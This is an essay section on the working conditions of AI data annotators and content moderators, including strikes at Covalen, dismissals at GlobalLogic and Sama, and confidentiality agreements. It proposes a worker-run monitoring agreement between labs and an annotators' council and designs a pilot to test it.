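Workers at Covalen, a Dublin company that moderates content and trains AI systems for Meta, have gone on strike. Covalen announced 420 job cuts in November 2025, and about 300 people eventually lost their jobs. Many of them did annotation. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) describes this as looking at and assessing online content, so the work may not have included comparing model answers. Strikers said the company offered only the redundancy pay that Irish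 law requires, which is nothing for anyone with less than two years' service. The Communications Workers' Union (CWU) called strikes in January for better terms and the right to negotiate for its members. Covalen said it respected the right to strike but remained committed to "direct and meaningful dialogue".

RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* reports that Covalen announced about 700 more job cuts in April 2026, mostly in an AI project. More strikes followed in May. By late July, the CWU was still fighting for recognition and said that many of those who had lost their jobs had received no redundancy pay (CWU, 2026). According to The Journal, the union had more than 300 members at Covalen in May, out of roughly 2,000 staff in Dublin.

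The strikes suggest that pressure on a vendor alone won't achieve much. Covalen could have paid people more when they left, but it couldn't restore work that Meta no longer wanted. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers won its contracts by campaigning against the buyers. No annotators' organisation appears to have a comparable contract with a lab.

### How scattered annotators find each other

Unlike tomato pickers, who can talk in the field, annotators who work at home may never meet a colleague. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman addressed this problem in 2008 with Turkopticon, a website and browser extension that let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the clients who posted tasks, including on how fairly and promptly they paid. Other workers saw the ratings next to the tasks and could avoid the worst clients. Nobody needed permission from Amazon or the clients, and workers could contribute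 without revealing their names to either.

Ratings can warn workers away from a bad client, but they can't recover unpaid wages or restore a closed account. Workers also need to know whom they are rating. Mechanical Turk showed them the name of the client's account, whereas an annotator on a modern platform may see only a project nickname. Turkopticon has still influenced later organising. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which annotators research their own working conditions, lists Krystal Kauffman of Turkopticon among its convenors.

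Organisers have also made contact across borders. Kenyan annotators started their association after meeting members of a German works council, who gave them advice and recorded a message for the launch. In late November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, a network for annotators and other data workers. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that it plans to spend two years building its membership and supporting labour disputes, with a world congress in autumn 2027. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funds the group. Data Workers United will need another source of income if the grant ends.

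These contacts are too recent to show whether the groups can monitor anything together. The groups are also small compared with the workforce. Outlier alone reportedly has over a thousand times as many freelancers as the Kenyan association has members.

### Dismissals, gag clauses and vanishing work

Annotators at GlobalLogic began joining the Alphabet Workers Union in early 2024. They allege that the company then banned them from using its internal social channels, which remote staff had relied on for social contact. Ricardo Levario, one of the most prominent organisers, kept using the channels and lost his job in February 2025. According to HR Grapevine (2025), he told reporters that GlobalLogic fired him days after he filed a whistleblower complaint. He and others complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such cases, but The Nation judged that they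 were unlikely to get a remedy because the Trump administration had incapacitated the board.

Larger cuts followed that summer. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in at least two rounds in August, while Rojas gives a figure of almost 250 in September. Many workers believed that GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for their working conditions, though Google also audits its suppliers and has a code of conduct for them.

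A monitor with access to staff records could look for retaliation by checking whether people who had complained were more likely to lose their jobs than others on the same project. This comparison is impossible when a client ends a whole project, because everyone on it loses work together. In Spain, a minority union is asking a court to cancel 2,062 redundancies at Telus, which moderated content for Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the affected workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The union calls the cuts retaliation, and the timing is suspicious but doesn't prove it. Telus said it had lost the Meta contract, and the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

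Work can disappear before any investigator could arrive. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that Sama's workers in Nairobi had seen intimate footage captured by Meta's smart glasses. A night-shift worker, identified by the pseudonym Grace, said in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) that Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day of the report. Managers then looked for whoever had spoken to the press and threatened to "deal with" them. Sama made mass redundancies in April. Grace's only information about why Meta ended the contract came from her managers, and neither company replied to Arends.

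A change of vendor or country can have the same effect. Two organisers of the African moderators' union lost their jobs when their project moved from Sama to another vendor, Majorel, shortly before their contracts were due to end. They believe this was retaliation. In March 2024 Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, cut off many annotators in Kenya, who say it still owed them money. Scale acknowledged reducing its business in Kenya, but said it had closed the accounts for rule breaches and paid for all completed tasks.

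These cases help explain why people stay quiet. Of the 63 respondents who answered Pidoux and colleagues' question about problems at work, 52 reported fear of reprisal and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements. Most were former content moderators, but confidentiality agreements are common in annotation too. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan annotator living in Colombia, told Rojas that a former employer owed her about $900 for three months' work. She couldn't name the company because she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

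Kinyua (2026), in *Human Capital*, thinks that publicly naming big technology companies is the most effective tactic, because they dislike bad publicity. She also says that annotators often don't know which company they are working for. The tactic therefore depends on information that vendors withhold, and annotators who have that information take a serious risk by using it. If Grace's account is right, she and her colleagues lost their jobs because of the bad publicity about Meta's glasses.

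### Who has leverage over whom?

Supporters of worker-run monitoring can point to the great power labs have over vendors. In 2025 Google said it would stop working with Scale AI after Meta announced its investment in the company, reportedly because Google feared Meta would learn about its plans. Google had reportedly provided about $150 million, or a fifth of Scale's revenue. A month later Scale announced it was cutting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors, as Silva recounts. Labs could also threaten to leave vendors over unpaid wages.

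Labs already set some of the terms on which annotators work. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its subcontractors to pay annotators at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it has rules on fair pay and safety and acts against subcontractors that break them. Amazon screens the vendors it recommends to its cloud customers for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for labour conditions. A binding agreement could start by letting annotators enforce the standards that labs say they already have.

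Sceptics reply that this power is just as useful for getting rid of annotators who ask for more. A lab can send its next batch of comparisons to another country, whereas a supermarket that wants Florida tomatoes has to buy them from Florida. GlobalLogic paid its experienced annotators $28 to $32 an hour, then brought in others through outside contractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Some annotators said they were training an AI system that could replace them.

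Demand for annotators may also fall whatever they do. Meta told RTÉ that more advanced AI would reduce its reliance on outside vendors for enforcing content rules on its platforms. Labs can also get preference labels from a model, far more cheaply than from people. But a lab that still pays for human judgments despite the price gap must think they add something, so it probably wouldn't abandon them over a modest pay rise.

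Annotators' bargaining power varies a good deal. Covalen found new roles for 108 of the people it had planned to make redundant, and most of those 108 reportedly had long service or spoke a sought-after European language. Lawyers and doctors who grade specialist answers are presumably also hard to replace. Someone who compares everyday English answers has much less bargaining power and probably needs a complaint line more.

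Labs therefore have power over vendors, but they have little reason to use it on annotators' behalf unless a contract obliges them to. The contract would also have to make it expensive for a lab to drop a vendor over a complaint. The Fair Food Program needed such a rule less because its growers couldn't move their fields.

### One possible agreement

The following agreement is an illustration. No lab or annotators' organisation has proposed it.

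- Three or more labs sign a contract with a named worker body, here called the Annotators' Council. Groups such as the Data Labelers Association and the Alphabet Workers Union would have seats on it, and annotators would elect the other members. Either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration.
- The contract covers everyone who produces human feedback for those labs, in any country and through any chain of subcontractors. Vendors must accept it to receive work.
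- The Council runs a complaint line outside the vendors' systems. People can use it for a year after a vendor closes their account.
- Confidentiality agreements don't apply to pay, hours or treatment, or to anything an annotator tells an investigator about them.
- Vendors and labs give the Council pay and task logs without names.
- The labs pay into a common fund, which assigns investigators to cases at random.
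- Labs stop sending new projects to a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.
- A lab that cancels a project without a month's notice pays the annotators a month's wages.

A project code could solve the problem of unnamed clients. Every task would show a code that only the Council could match to a lab. An annotator could then complain about "project 417" without knowing which lab it belonged to, and the lab could keep an unreleased product secret.

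For the logs, the vendor would give each annotator a random identifier and use it in both the payment file and the task file. The lab would add the same identifier to its own record of when each task began and ended. The Council could then compare hours with pay without learning anyone's name, and would publish averages only for groups of at least 20 people. The files would contain no screenshots, keystrokes or answers. Some labs could easily supply their part. Grace, for example, said she did nearly all her work for Meta on Meta's own software, which also tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks.

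The vendor could still link the identifiers to names because it created them, so investigators should never ask for one person's file. If someone complained about unpaid waiting, investigators would request a month of records for the whole project so that the vendor couldn't tell who had complained. This wouldn't protect a person who complained about a private conversation with a supervisor. For those cases, the contract could bar the vendor from closing a complainant's account for 90 days without an investigator's approval, except in an emergency such as a data leak.

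Suspending a vendor could hurt its annotators as well as its managers. The labs could reduce this harm by letting existing projects finish and asking other vendors to offer work to the displaced annotators first. The payment for sudden cancellations would be affordable. At Grace's monthly salary of about $230, a month's wages for 1,000 people would be about $230,000, less than half the price of the smallish data contract that Lambert describes.

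The lab's signature on the agreement matters as well as its money. Kinyua says a Kenyan law passed in 2024 allows workers to sue an outsourcing company but not its big technology client. If she is right, a contract with the lab could let workers bring claims against it in arbitration that they could not bring in Kenyan courts.

Labs would have reasonable objections. Rival companies can break competition law by jointly setting pay or boycotting a supplier, so the labs' lawyers would need to approve the design. Labs might also worry that a complaint line would help people who cheat or rent other people's accounts. Investigators could uphold a claim for unpaid work without restoring an account that was used against the rules. They might also have to hide the person's identity from the vendor, since few people who rent accounts would call otherwise.

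### What it could prove about the feedback

The agreement would provide good evidence for some of the claims a lab might make about its feedback, but not for all of them.

| Claim | What the agreement would show | What the lab would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fair conditions | Pay for all hours worked, treatment by managers, and whether people can complain safely | Occasional independent audits of the Council's own work |
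| Sound incentives | Whether time limits, rejections and bonuses reward careful work | Trials that measure how long careful work takes |
| A rater pool as described | Reports of rented accounts and of experts who didn't do the work | Tracing random labels to the people who made them |
| Good labels | Warnings about confusing instructions or impossible deadlines | Gold questions, repeated items and the other label checks |

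Checking who is in the rater pool would put the Council in an awkward position. An annotator who reports a rented account may deprive a colleague of their only income, and an organisation that exposes such people will soon lose their trust. It would be better for a separate auditor to trace the labels.

Worker-run monitoring shouldn't judge the labels, because annotators' representatives have an interest in blaming bad labels on bad conditions, just as labs have an interest in blaming careless annotators. But annotators can tell a lab about shared errors that its tests miss. If an instruction misleads everyone, the first sign may be a call from an annotator who thinks it makes no sense.

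### A pilot that could fail

Two or three labs could try the agreement for a year on 40 projects with about 100 annotators each. Researchers would randomly assign 20 projects to worker-run monitoring and the other 20 to ordinary audits with the same budget. No annotator should work on projects in both groups, because the complaint line would then affect the comparison. All 40 projects would have the same minimum pay and rule on cancelled projects, so that any difference came from the monitoring.

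A sample of annotators on every project would keep private records of their hours, as in the proposed test of auditors, and give them only to the researchers. The researchers would use these records to measure how much unpaid work there was and how much of it each kind of monitoring found. If the share of unpaid time typically varied by about 10 percentage points from project to project, the pilot would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points between the two groups. It would probably miss a smaller improvement.

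The labs and the Council should agree in advance which results would count as failure. One such result would be the Council's investigators finding no more of the recorded violations than ordinary auditors did. Worker-run monitoring costs more to set up, and the main reason to pay for it is to get more accurate information about working conditions.

Reprisals against annotators who complain would also count against it. The Fair Food Program receives about 14 complaints a year for every 1,000 workers. At that rate, the 2,000 annotators in the monitored group would make about 28 a year. If one annotator in ten ordinarily loses access to a project within three months, about three of the 28 who complained would lose access even without reprisals, and the chance of seven or more losing it would be only about 2 per cent. Seven or more would therefore suggest that the agreement wasn't protecting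 people. If hardly anyone complained even though the private records showed widespread unpaid work, annotators probably didn't trust the complaint line.

The researchers should also track every annotator's total earnings for the year, including those of annotators who left. Suppose monitoring raised effective pay from $12 to $15 an hour, but the labs moved so much work elsewhere that the average week fell from 20 hours to 15. Annotators would earn $225 a week instead of $240. If that happened on the monitored projects and not on the others, the agreement would have made annotators poorer, even if the monitors had found every violation.
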